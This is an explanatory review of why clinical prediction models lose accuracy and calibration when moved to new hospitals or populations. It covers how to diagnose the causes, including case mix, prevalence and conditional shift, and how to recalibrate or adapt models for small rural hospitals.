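| The average risk | 8% |
| Twice the average risk | 44% |
| At least one cut-off between half and twice the average risk | 91% |

The 91% figure counts a model as harmful if it does worse than a simple policy at any cut-off in the range, even one no doctor would use. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic. They found that an imported model is safest when treating and not treating are about equally good for the average patient. It is riskier when doctors use it to pick out the few people who can safely go without a treatment that helps most patients. Adjusting the models' intercepts and slopes to the new patients reduced the figure from 91% to 53%.

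The loss in AUC from an ordinary move between hospitals is probably smaller than these results suggest. Trial patients are usually more alike than a hospital's patients, and many of the trials were old. All the models dated from 2015 or earlier.

### Moves that cost little

The losses were much smaller in a study of American intensive care units. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* uses records from 179 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, but its tests between individual hospitals cover only the ten largest. Singh and colleagues built a logistic regression model at each of the ten, using 14 predictors such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and tested it at the other nine.

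The median AUC at the new hospital was 0.80, 0.018 lower than at the original hospital. The AUC rose by 0.03 or more in at least a quarter of the comparisons and fell by at least 0.065 in another quarter. Chance explains some of this spread, because Singh and colleagues measured each model's AUC at its own hospital on only about 163 patients, of whom roughly 6 to 15 would have died at a typical hospital.

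Calibration worsened more than ranking, with a median calibration slope of 0.85. Performance also differed between groups of patients in ways the averages did not show. The share of deaths that a model missed typically differed by about 9 percentage points between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients and all other patients, though not always in the same direction.

When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals into four regions and moved models between them, the median loss in AUC was only 0.001 and the slope was 0.97. Pooling meant that each model was trained on a wider variety of hospitals and about three times as many patients, so it is unclear from this study which change helped. All the hospitals also belonged to the same remote monitoring programme, so their data may be more alike than those of unconnected hospitals.

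*Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) found similarly small losses in England. Its models predicted heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years, using the records of 1.1 million general practice patients. They were trained on most of the country and tested in three northern regions. Conventional models, including one based on QRISK3, lost about 0.01 in AUC. A deep learning model that used each patient's whole medical history lost 0.02 to 0.04.

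But the deep learning model was still the best in the new regions. For heart failure, its AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.909, while QRISK3's fell from 0.895 to 0.883, so a hospital that chose the model with the smaller drop would have chosen the one with the lower AUC.

The English regions share a national health service, and their data came from one research database, which probably limited differences in how variables were measured. The study compares whole regions, each with its own cities and countryside, so it does not show how performance would change if a model moved between urban and rural areas.

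Results for medical imaging are more mixed. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed only six studies and found a median loss in AUC of about 0.03. A model's sensitivity can stay stable while its false alarms increase. When researchers tested a system for detecting broken necks on older injured patients, its sensitivity was 86%, compared with 85% before, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms among people without a fracture rose from 6% to 30%. Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

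### Familiar and unfamiliar populations

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) collected 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, of AI systems already in clinical use or approved for it. They compared the systems' accuracy (the share of answers that were correct) with that of clinicians judging the same cases. They counted a population as familiar if it came from the country or city where developers had built the system.

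| | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar populations | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Unfamiliar populations | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The two rows come from different studies of different systems, so the gap of about 9 percentage points between them doesn't measure how much accuracy a system loses when it moves. If the studies in familiar places more often involved easy tasks, such as spotting a large tumour on a scan, the averages would differ even if no system had lost any accuracy. Accuracy also depends on how common a disease is. If only 5% of patients have it, a system that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time.

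The clinicians' accuracy was only 1 percentage point lower in the unfamiliar populations, so the cases there were probably not much harder. This suggests that part of the loss is real, but it is only a rough check because the clinicians also differed between studies.

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI loses its advantage in unfamiliar populations but still performs about as well as clinicians. The second conclusion is less certain. The difference of 2.2 percentage points between AI and clinicians could be due to chance, but that does not prove they perform equally well. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was right 76.7% of the time and clinicians 82.2%. That difference was not significant either, but only about eight groups of patients came from those countries, and none came from low-income countries.

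### What does one external validation prove?

Since results vary this much, researchers disagree about how much a hospital can learn from a test of a model done elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a single external validation is "only a snapshot" of one place at one time. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals, and both change over the years.

One example is a model of death from covid-19, which researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but in a new group the AUC could plausibly be from 0.63 to 0.87, and deaths could be from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. A hospital that had seen only one of the 24 results might have expected the model to be excellent or nearly useless, depending on which result it saw.

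EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk was 5.6% at the start of a ten-year period, when 4.1% of patients died. By the end, its average predicted risk was 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. Its AUC did not steadily decline.

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation with "recurring local validation". Each hospital would test a model on its own past patients, then run it without showing the results to doctors, and keep checking it after it went into use. They argue that many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on biology, so nobody should expect them to perform equally well everywhere. They would want an explanation if a readmission model worked as well in Mumbai as in Palo Alto and Durham, North Carolina.

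Epic's readmission model had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.76 at three hospitals in and around Durham, and 0.69 in Lucerne. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so the predicted risks could still have been wrong in either place.

Others defend external validation. Riley and colleagues call it important but often neglected, and *From bedside to bench* (2026) describes it as essential for any model that people will use outside the setting where it was developed. Collins and colleagues give the example of an independent test in Britain, in which the Framingham score, recommended by national guidance at the time, was badly calibrated and had no net benefit at the cut-offs doctors were using. If each clinic had relied on its own small test, the problem might have taken much longer to find. Epic's first sepsis model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when the Michigan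 test drew attention to its weaknesses.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. *From bedside to bench* also says that no model is fully validated and that researchers must repeat their tests as populations and care change. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local test before a hospital starts using a model. Like Collins and colleagues, they object to journals requiring an external validation with every new model, because developers may then pick a small or convenient set of patients that makes the model look good.

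Researchers disagree about whether a hospital can learn anything useful from tests of a model elsewhere. Youssef and colleagues think external validation "may not even be necessary", partly because there is no proven way to measure how similar two populations are. The heart disease study suggests that this is too pessimistic. Experts judged similarity by reading about the patients, without knowing how well the models had originally performed, and the models performed better on the patients they judged similar. Tests at several hospitals can also show how widely performance varies, which a local test cannot. But a tenth hospital could not have used the results from the nine hospitals to predict whether its AUC would be 0.54 or 0.72, so it would still have needed its own test.

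Small hospitals may struggle to do that. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the event. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 2.2%, that means about 4,500 to 9,000 encounters. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year could collect them in one to two years, but it would need seven years to reach the 35,000 that Epic recommends for tuning, which is longer than the four years between Epic's first and second versions.

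## How can one find out why performance dropped?

A coding error, a different mix of patients and a change in the risk itself call for different repairs, so a hospital whose imported model does badly needs to find the cause. A problem at an early step can look like a problem at a later one, so it helps to check in this order:

1. Units, codes and definitions: do the predictors and the outcome mean the same thing in both places?
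2. Case mix: are the patients different?
3. Prevalence: is the outcome more or less common than the case mix would explain?
4. Changed relations: do the same predictor values carry a different risk?

### Start with the data

The simplest fault is a wrong unit. Some laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre, which gives a number about 88 times as large. A model developed with milligrams per decilitre would treat a healthy patient's result in micromoles per litre as a sign of severe kidney failure. Comparing the median and range of each predictor in the two populations would reveal the mistake.

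Differences in how predictors are measured and how the outcome is defined are harder to see. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues found in simulations that measuring predictors differently in two places can worsen a model's calibration and its ability to rank patients by risk, sometimes so much that the model is no longer clinically useful. The outcome definition needs checking too, because the measured AUC of Epic's sepsis model varied with the definition of sepsis.

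Statistical tests can also point to a changed definition. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, where its accuracy was 6.1% lower. They tested whether case mix or changed risks had seriously reduced accuracy in any sizeable group of patients, then looked for variables that could explain the loss. The number of emergency visits ranked highest for both case mix and changed risks, which can be a sign that a variable's definition has changed. The two hospitals' data did count these visits differently. After the researchers corrected the count, case mix no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group. Without checking the definition, they might have concluded that the safety-net patients used emergency departments differently.

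### Are the patients different?

Researchers can compare two groups of patients by testing how well a model distinguishes between them. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) call such a model a membership model in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. Researchers pool the development and target patients, label each one by origin, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the original model's predictors and the outcome. An AUC close to 0.5 means the groups are nearly indistinguishable, and a higher AUC means they differ more.

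Debray and colleagues tried this with a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. They built the model on 1,295 primary care patients, 22% of whom had a clot, and tested it in three other groups. Its AUC was 0.79 in the original patients.

| | Primary care A | Primary care B | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Patients with a clot | 16% | 13% | 23% |
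| AUC of the membership model | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of the clot model | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Group A closely resembled the development patients, so Debray and colleagues consider validation in that group a test of reproducibility rather than transportability. Group B and the hospital patients were harder tests. The model ranked these patients better than it ranked the development patients, as one would expect, because its scores were more spread out among them.

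The membership AUC measures how different the patients are, but not how much that difference affects the model's performance. In group A, the model's predictions were clearly too high even though the patients looked similar to the development patients. A membership model that included postcodes would separate city patients from rural ones perfectly, even if postcodes had nothing to do with clots, so the choice of variables is important. A more recent study, *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*, included the outcomes, gender and all the predictors in its membership model.

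A second tool is the AUC expected from case mix alone, which Gulati and colleagues calculated for their 104 heart disease models. A computer simulates an outcome for each target patient from the model's predicted risk, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has the event in about a fifth of the simulations. After at least 100 simulations per patient, the AUC for the simulated outcomes shows how well the model would rank these patients if all its predictions were right. A gap between this AUC and the actual one suggests errors in the model.

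*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* applies the method to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. The model had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it. Two of the later trials gave almost the same result for different reasons:

| Trial | Expected AUC | Actual AUC | AUC after refitting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
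| SLIN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

In SLIN, case mix explains most of the small loss. In HIT II, the patients were more varied, which should have raised the AUC to 0.77, but errors in the model cancelled the gain. Refitting the weights recovered only half of the 0.08 shortfall in AUC, so the predictors seem to have been less informative in that trial.

*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, which concerns patients with a brain haemorrhage, attributes the gap between the actual and the expected AUC to case mix. This seems to be the same mix-up as in Van Calster and colleagues' account of the heart disease models.

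### Is the outcome rarer, or has the risk changed?

Clots were less common in group A than in the development data (16% of patients versus 22%). Case mix can't explain the difference, because the model's average score, and so the clot rate it predicted, was almost the same in both. The remaining explanations are a prevalence shift and a conditional shift.

In a pure prevalence shift, fewer clots should have meant slightly fewer abnormal D-dimer results, since this blood test is more often abnormal in people with a clot. Instead, the share of abnormal results was slightly higher in group A (72%, compared with 69%). That difference could be due to chance, but it hints that patients with the same results had a lower risk in group A, which would be a conditional shift. Researchers with the individual records could check whether patients with clots were similar in the two groups, and whether patients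 without clots were too.

The hospital patients, by contrast, scored lower on average than the development patients but had more clots than predicted. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacks important predictors. For example, family doctors may send patients to hospital because of warning signs that the model leaves out.

Researchers can refit the model in the target population and compare the weights to find out which relations have changed, but this is unreliable in small groups. The weight for an abnormal D-dimer result was 2.43 in the development data and 3.95 in group A, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weight for taking the contraceptive pill fell from 0.76 to −7.02 in group B, but almost nobody there took it, so the new weight is meaningless. Comparing weights also does not show how much each change affects performance.

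### Splitting the loss by reweighting

Reweighting measures how much of the loss comes from case mix and how much from changed risks. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a version of it, and the basic calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a membership model using only the predictors, without the outcome.
2. Give each development patient a weight equal to the odds that someone with those predictor values comes from the target population. If the two samples differ in size, adjust the odds for that.
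3. Calculate the prediction model's error in the reweighted development patients, who now have the target population's case mix but keep their own outcomes.
4. Compare this with the error in the original development patients and in the target patients.

The two differences add up to the total loss:

case-mix part = reweighted development error − development error

conditional part = target error − reweighted development error

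Suppose a rural hospital has built a model that predicts whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days, and a city hospital wants to use it. Each hospital has 1,000 patients. The model gives a risk of 10% to patients with no earlier admission that year and 40% to the others, which exactly matches the readmission rates at the rural hospital. At the city hospital, more patients have had an earlier admission, and those patients are readmitted more often than the same group at the rural hospital, perhaps because they live closer.

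| Earlier admission | Rural patients | City patients | Weight | Predicted risk | Readmitted, rural | Readmitted, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 800 | 500 | 0.625 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Yes | 200 | 500 | 2.5 | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The weights are 500/800 and 500/200. The measure of error is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the patient returns, 0 if not), so lower is better. For rural patients with an earlier admission it is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24. For patients without one it is 0.09 in both hospitals, and for city patients with one it is 0.28. The averages are:

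- Rural patients: 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.120
- Reweighted rural patients: 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.165
- City patients: 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.185

The model's error rises by 0.065, of which 0.045 comes from case mix and 0.020 from the changed risk. Only the 0.020 can be repaired in this example. A perfect city model using the same predictor would predict 10% and 60%, and its Brier score would still be 0.165, because outcomes are harder to predict for patients with an earlier admission. In practice, some of the case-mix part may also be repairable if the model was already wrong for a kind of patient who was rare in the development data.

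The same idea works for other measures of performance. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* uses weighting to separate the effect of case mix on the AUC from the effect of predictor coefficients that do not generalise.

### Giving each change a share of the loss

The split depends on which change is made first. The example changed the case mix first and the risks second. If the risks change first, while the case mix is still rural, the error rises from 0.120 to 0.128, so the changed risks account for only 0.008 and case mix for 0.057. Neither order is more correct. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, average each change's contribution over all possible orders. The averages here are 0.051 for case mix and 0.014 for the changed risks, which again add up to 0.065.

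Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use this rule to divide a loss in performance among more than two changes. They start with a diagram of which variables cause which, and use it to split the joint distribution into one piece for each variable or group of variables, such as the distribution of age, or of vital signs at a given age. For every combination of pieces, they use weights to estimate the model's error if only those pieces had changed to their target versions. A piece's share is the error it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the pieces could be changed. A share can be negative because some changes make prediction easier.

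They tried the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The Brier score was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. But the researchers had partly created the age difference. Earlier work had found only small losses between such regions, so they drew a new Midwestern training sample in which patients under 63 were five times as likely to be included as older ones.

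The result shows that the method can detect a known change, but not that age explains 29.5% of the loss when a real model moves from the Midwest to the South. Even in the altered data, nobody knows the correct share. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6%, but this partly reversed the researchers' own change. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

In a later application, *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) examined software that marks multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. Seven experts had marked the lesions on scans of 53 patients from four centres, and the study measured how well the software's markings overlapped with theirs. When the software was trained on one expert's markings and tested on another's, differences in marking accounted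 for an average loss of 7.4% and differences in the scans for 1.6%. When it was tested at a new centre, differences in the scans accounted for 6.5% and differences in marking for 2.6%. The pattern is plausible, but each average was smaller than its standard deviation, so the amounts varied widely between comparisons.

For a single model, swapping the two populations reverses the sign of every share of the performance change. Researchers who have explained why a rural model performs worse in the city therefore learn nothing new by running the calculation backwards. To explain how an urban model would perform in rural areas, they would need to analyse that model separately.

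### When the explanation may be wrong

Reweighting works badly when the populations barely overlap. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 patients in a rural hospital's data are on a ventilator, compared with 100 of 1,000 in the city. Each of the two rural patients would get a weight of 50, and together they would represent a tenth of the city's patients. Cai and colleagues therefore compare risks only among kinds of patients who are reasonably common in both places, and report the loss from unfamiliar patients separately. They tested this on a model that predicts whether people have a job, training it only on people aged 25 or under and then using it on all adults. Their method correctly attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar people.

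A missing predictor can look like a change in the relation between the predictors and the outcome. Cai and colleagues also trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and deliberately left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the loss to a conditional shift, but adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When much of a loss is attributed to conditional shift, the model may therefore lack a predictor, such as distance to hospital, rather than the disease behaving differently.

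The Shapley method also depends on the causal diagram, which the data usually can't confirm. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same drop in performance is attributed entirely to the predictor if the predictor causes the outcome, and entirely to the outcome if the outcome causes the predictor.

The conditional part can't be calculated without outcomes from the target population. In the readmission example, a city hospital with only its patients' predictor values could calculate the reweighted error of 0.165, but not the true error of 0.185. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that the reweighted figure is a valid estimate of performance in the target population if patients with the same predictor values have the same risk in both places, but that is what the hospital wants to find out. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain why a model's predictions have changed. This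 doesn't require outcomes, but it can't show whether the predictions have become less accurate. Recorded outcomes can also mislead. If rural doctors miss more diagnoses than city doctors, the difference will appear as a conditional shift.

Finally, these methods need a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which the correct share for the conditional shift was 0.169. With samples of 100 to 5,000, the typical error was between 0.11 and 0.18, about as large as the share. The error fell to about 0.04 only with samples of 50,000. Singh and colleagues test simpler yes-or-no questions, which usually requires less data. But in one simulation with 8,000 people from each population, their tests detected a changed risk in a small subgroup only 56% of the time.

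Small samples can also make case mix look less important than it is. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) found that reweighting recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, and concludes that case mix and prevalence alone cannot explain the loss. The paper also says that reweighting probably failed because there was too little data, which weakens that conclusion. Changing the effects of fewer than a third of the predictors recovered 90% of the lost performance, which is better evidence for it.

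None of these studies compared rural with urban patients. A small rural hospital would probably have too few patients for a reliable Shapley analysis. It could still check units and codes, and it could calculate the AUC expected from its case mix without outcome data.

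## How can a model be adapted to a new population, and who is able to do it?

A hospital that knows why an imported model performs poorly can choose how to fix it, from changing one number to building a new model. Bigger changes can correct more kinds of error, but they need data from more local patients, and small rural hospitals have few patients.

| Repair | What the hospital changes | What it can correct | Local data needed (rough) |
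|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The predicted risk at which staff act | Too many or too few alerts | 100 patients with the event |
| New intercept | Everyone's log odds, by the same amount | A prevalence shift, or a conditional shift that affects everyone alike | 100 patients with the event |
| New intercept and slope | Also how spread out the predictions are | Predictions that are too extreme or too cautious | 200 to 2,000 patients with the event |
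| Refitted weights | The weight of each predictor | A conditional shift in particular predictors | More for every predictor |
| New predictors | The information the model uses | A conditional shift caused by something the model leaves out | As for refitting, with the new predictor recorded |
| Full rebuild | Everything, including the shape of the equation | Any shift that local data reveal | As much as for any new model |

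A correct model needs no repair after a change in case mix. If a laboratory reports results in other units, the hospital should convert them. If local records omit many diagnoses, every repair in the table will fit the model to those incomplete records, so its predictions will miss those diagnoses too.

### Recalibrating the predictions

Recalibration usually means replacing each predicted risk p with a corrected risk p′, using a formula called Platt scaling:

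logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here "logit" means the log odds. The hospital estimates a and b by running the calibration regression on its own patients' data. If it fixes b at 1, only the intercept changes.

Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 0.64. A predicted risk of 40% has log odds of −0.41. Multiplying by 0.64 and subtracting 0.5 gives −0.76, which is a risk of 32%. Because b is below 1, the formula raises low predictions and lowers high ones:

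| Imported prediction | 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected prediction | 8% | 20% | 32% | 60% |

The order of the patients stays the same, so recalibration cannot improve the AUC.

The data needed depend on the number of events and, for the slope, on how widely the model's scores vary. When events are fairly uncommon, the margins of error are roughly:

margin for the intercept alone = 2 / √events

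margin for the slope = 2 / (s × √events)

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted log odds among patients with the event. With 100 events, a hospital can estimate the intercept to within 0.2, which puts everyone's odds right to within about 20%. A well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.85 typically has an s of about 1.5, so the same 100 events give the slope to within 0.14. With an AUC of 0.63, s is about 0.5 and the margin is 0.4. Reducing that margin to 0.1 would take about 1,800 events. A weak model therefore needs far more data to recalibrate than a strong one.

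Refitting the weights is even harder. If 10% of patients have a predictor that makes no difference to their risk, a refit using data with 100 events could still estimate its odds ratio as anywhere from about 0.5 to 2. Statisticians can reduce this error by penalising changes, so that each weight stays near its original value unless the local data strongly contradict it.

Adding a predictor can help more than refitting the old ones. In Hyderabad, new predictors raised the AUC far more than refitting the imported diabetes scores did. Adding a term for urbanisation to the German cardiac arrest score corrected its miscalibration in non-urban areas. Another option is to build a separate model for each group, but Glazer and colleagues prefer to keep updating one postpartum model because they think separate models could fragment care.

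### Exchanging models between Seoul and Chengdu

Recalibration may be necessary even where a model has not moved. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model*, trained one neural network on operations at a hospital in Seoul and another on operations at a hospital in Chengdu, then tested both at each hospital. This compares each imported model with a local one on the same patients, although it is not a rural–urban test because both hospitals are in big cities.

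| Tested in | Deaths | Local model: AUC | Local model: slope | Imported model: AUC | Imported model: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 128 | 0.937 | 0.35 | 0.908 | 0.49 |
| Chengdu | 53 | 0.907 | 0.40 | 0.878 | 0.28 |

The imported model's AUC was 0.029 below the local model's in both cities. The calibration slopes were poor everywhere, including in the city where each model was trained, so the move cannot be the main cause. The training method is a more likely cause. Only about 0.5% of patients died, and Huang and colleagues gave deaths extra weight during training, which inflates predicted risks. According to their calibration figures for the Seoul model in Seoul, patients with a predicted risk of 50% had a true risk of about 1.7%.

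Hospitals that use such a model only to trigger alerts can set a local threshold instead of recalibrating it. In Seoul, a threshold of 34% predicted risk caught about 80% of deaths, but the true risk at that threshold was only about 1.3%. The threshold would work for alerts, but a doctor who told a family that the patient had a 34% chance of dying would greatly overstate the risk.

Huang and colleagues recommend that each hospital first decide how many alerts per 1,000 operations its staff can handle. It should then choose a target sensitivity, set the threshold using local data, recalibrate if necessary, and keep counting false alarms and missed deaths. In Chengdu, the local model gave 127 false alarms per 1,000 operations when it caught 81% of deaths, and 235 when it caught 91%. A small hospital might be able to respond to 127 false alarms per 1,000 operations but not 235.

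### A readmission score in three Tennessee hospitals

*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* shows how quickly a small hospital runs short of data for recalibrating a model. The study examined LACE+, a score that predicts unplanned readmission or death within 30 days of discharge, in a network with one urban academic hospital and two hospitals in mainly rural communities. The researchers counted only readmissions. They recalibrated the score on one year's patients and tested it on the next year's, from 2021 to 2024.

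| | Urban hospital | Rural hospital 1 | Rural hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Records needed for recalibration | 14,224 | 16,461 | 15,299 |
| Records available, on average | 42,303 | 3,187 | 905 |

(The urban requirement is 14,224 in the abstract and 14,244 in the detailed results.) At recent patient numbers, the first rural hospital would need about four years to collect enough records and the second at least ten, and care could change a good deal in that time.

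The sample size requirements come from guidelines for estimating calibration precisely, including the slope. They are high partly because LACE+ is weak at ranking patients by risk. In the study's intensive care data, where the AUC was 0.79 to 0.85, hospitals needed only about 3,400 to 7,000 records. A hospital that wanted to update only the intercept would need fewer. If 12% of the 905 patients at the second rural hospital were readmitted, it would have about 109 readmissions, enough to estimate the intercept to within about 0.2. The study always fitted both the intercept and the slope, so it does not show whether updating the intercept alone would have been adequate.

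The urban hospital's recalibration formula produced worse calibration at the rural hospitals than at the urban hospital. Pooling all three hospitals' records provided more than enough data but produced almost the same result, because 88% to 97% of the pooled records were urban. For example, if the urban hospital needs no correction, a rural hospital needs every patient's log odds lowered by 0.5, and 90% of the records are urban, the pooled formula will lower them by only about 0.05.

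Using only a rural hospital's own records brought calibration closer to the ideal on average, but the results varied more from year to year. The researchers then tried oversampling, which copies randomly chosen records until there are enough. They report that this worked at the first rural hospital but not at the second, where they suspect overfitting.

In principle, oversampling can't be the reason for the success. Copying 3,187 records about five times yields 16,461 rows but no new patients, so the formula fitted to the copies should be nearly the same as the one fitted to the originals.

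A compromise that the study did not test is partial pooling, in which each hospital's correction lies between its own estimate and the network's average. The weight given to its own estimate is:

weight = V / (V + E²)

V is the variance of the true corrections across hospitals, and E is the standard error of the hospital's own estimate. If the true corrections have a standard deviation of 0.3, V is 0.09. A hospital with 100 events then has an E of about 0.1 and keeps 90% of its own correction, while one with 10 events has an E of about 0.32 and keeps 47%. The method needs enough hospitals to estimate V, so it would suit a large network better than one with three members.

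### Can invented patients fill the gap?

Another way to enlarge a small data set is to train a program on real records and have it generate artificial ones. The researchers lacked the full inputs to the Tennessee score, so they tested this method by predicting deaths in American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. They grouped hospitals by number of beds within each region, built a model on data from the group with the largest hospitals, and recalibrated it for the other groups.

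They measured how far the calibration intercept and slope were from 0 and 1, so a smaller distance is better. These are the four groups of smaller hospitals that had too few records:

| Group | Own records | Copied records | Pooled records | Best fully synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Northeast 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Northeast 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
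| South 3 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

In this table, the hospitals' own records or the pooled records always did better than synthetic data from deep learning, although the abstract says the synthetic data worked best. Copying records made almost no difference, as one would expect. A mixture of synthetic and copied records reportedly did best for the third Northeastern group. Synthetic data did better when the researchers drew individual hospitals at random instead of grouping them, though sometimes only slightly, as with 0.31 against 0.32 for pooled records.

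None of this shows that synthetic data would help the rural hospitals in Tennessee. The simulation used a different outcome and a stronger model, and it classified hospitals by size and region rather than as rural or urban. The Northeastern groups also had too few patients for a reliable test. A generator trained on the whole network can use patterns from other hospitals, but it can reflect what is unusual about a rural hospital only if that hospital's own records show it.

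### Training on many hospitals and holding some out

Developers can also train a model on data from several hospitals to prepare it for use in new places. Practices unique to one hospital then have less influence on the model's weights. In the American intensive care study described earlier, the AUC of models trained on whole regions barely fell when they were used elsewhere, though these models were also trained on more patients.

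To test such a model fairly, developers should hold out whole hospitals instead of random patients. With ten hospitals, they train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each hospital has been held out once. The spread of the ten results suggests how well the model would perform at an eleventh hospital, provided that hospital resembles the others. If most of the ten are urban, a good average is weak evidence that the model works at rural hospitals, and holding out all the rural hospitals together would be more informative.

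Some methods look for relations between predictors and outcomes that are the same at every hospital. One penalises a model for using predictors whose best weight differs between hospitals. Another minimises the error at the hospital where the model does worst, instead of the average error.

Suppose, for example, that the best weight for asthma in a model for pneumonia patients is −0.7 where patients quickly reach intensive care and +0.5 where they do not. Ordinary training on equal numbers of both groups gives a weight of about −0.1, which is wrong for both. A method that keeps only predictors with a stable relation to the outcome would drop asthma. This avoids the worst errors but loses information that every hospital could have used with a local weight.

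These methods also need many different sites, because a relation can look stable across three hospitals by chance. According to the audit of liver fibrosis models mentioned earlier, they have rarely beaten ordinary training, so developers should probably try ordinary training on varied hospitals first.

### Predicting childhood anaemia in 16 countries

Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, held out whole countries to test models that predict which children have anaemia. They used household surveys covering 68,856 children aged 6 to 59 months, with predictors such as age, growth, recent illnesses, household wealth and mother's education. They compared logistic regression, two kinds of decision-tree model and TabPFN, a foundation model for tables of data.

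When the models were trained on 15 countries and tested on the sixteenth, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.69. It varied more between countries than between methods, which rarely differed by more than 0.03 or 0.04. Guatemala had the best results, at 0.68 to 0.69, but models trained on Guatemalan children had reached 0.72 to 0.76. The surveys did not record malaria exposure or inherited blood disorders, which cause much anaemia in some countries, so a better algorithm could not have used them.

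The researchers also trained models on one country at a time and tested them on each of the others. Most AUCs were between 0.55 and 0.72, and a model that worked well from one country to another did not always work well in reverse. The model trained on Ghana's data was among the best when tested on other countries, but Ghana was also among the countries where other countries' models performed worst. Brima and colleagues think that larger and more varied populations make better training data, which fits the argument that urban models should transfer better than rural ones. But countries differ in many other ways, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of variety from the effects of sample size or data quality.

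In the 13 countries with enough data to compare groups, the models ranked rural and urban children by risk about equally well. Every training set contained both groups, so this compared subgroups and did not test moving a model from one population to the other. The study reports calibration only for models trained and tested in the same country, so it does not show whether predicted risks were accurate after a model was moved.

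### What a few local examples can add

Unlike the other methods, TabPFN comes pre-trained on a large collection of artificial data sets. A user gives it records of some local patients whose outcomes are known, along with a new patient's record, and it predicts the new patient's risk without changing its internal weights. It needs fewer local examples because it has already learned how variables in a table tend to be related.

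With data from fewer than about 200 local children, TabPFN had a higher AUC than the other methods. In Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia, its AUC was roughly 0.10 to 0.15 higher than that of logistic regression at the smallest sample sizes. The difference shrank as the samples grew, and the methods were nearly equal when all the data were used.

Despite the study's title, this experiment used examples from only one country at a time. It did not test whether adding data from a few local children improves a model trained on the other 15 countries, which is what a clinic with an imported model would need to know. The result suggests that a small hospital building its own model should consider TabPFN, but it does not suggest that a model built from 200 patients would be as good as an imported one.

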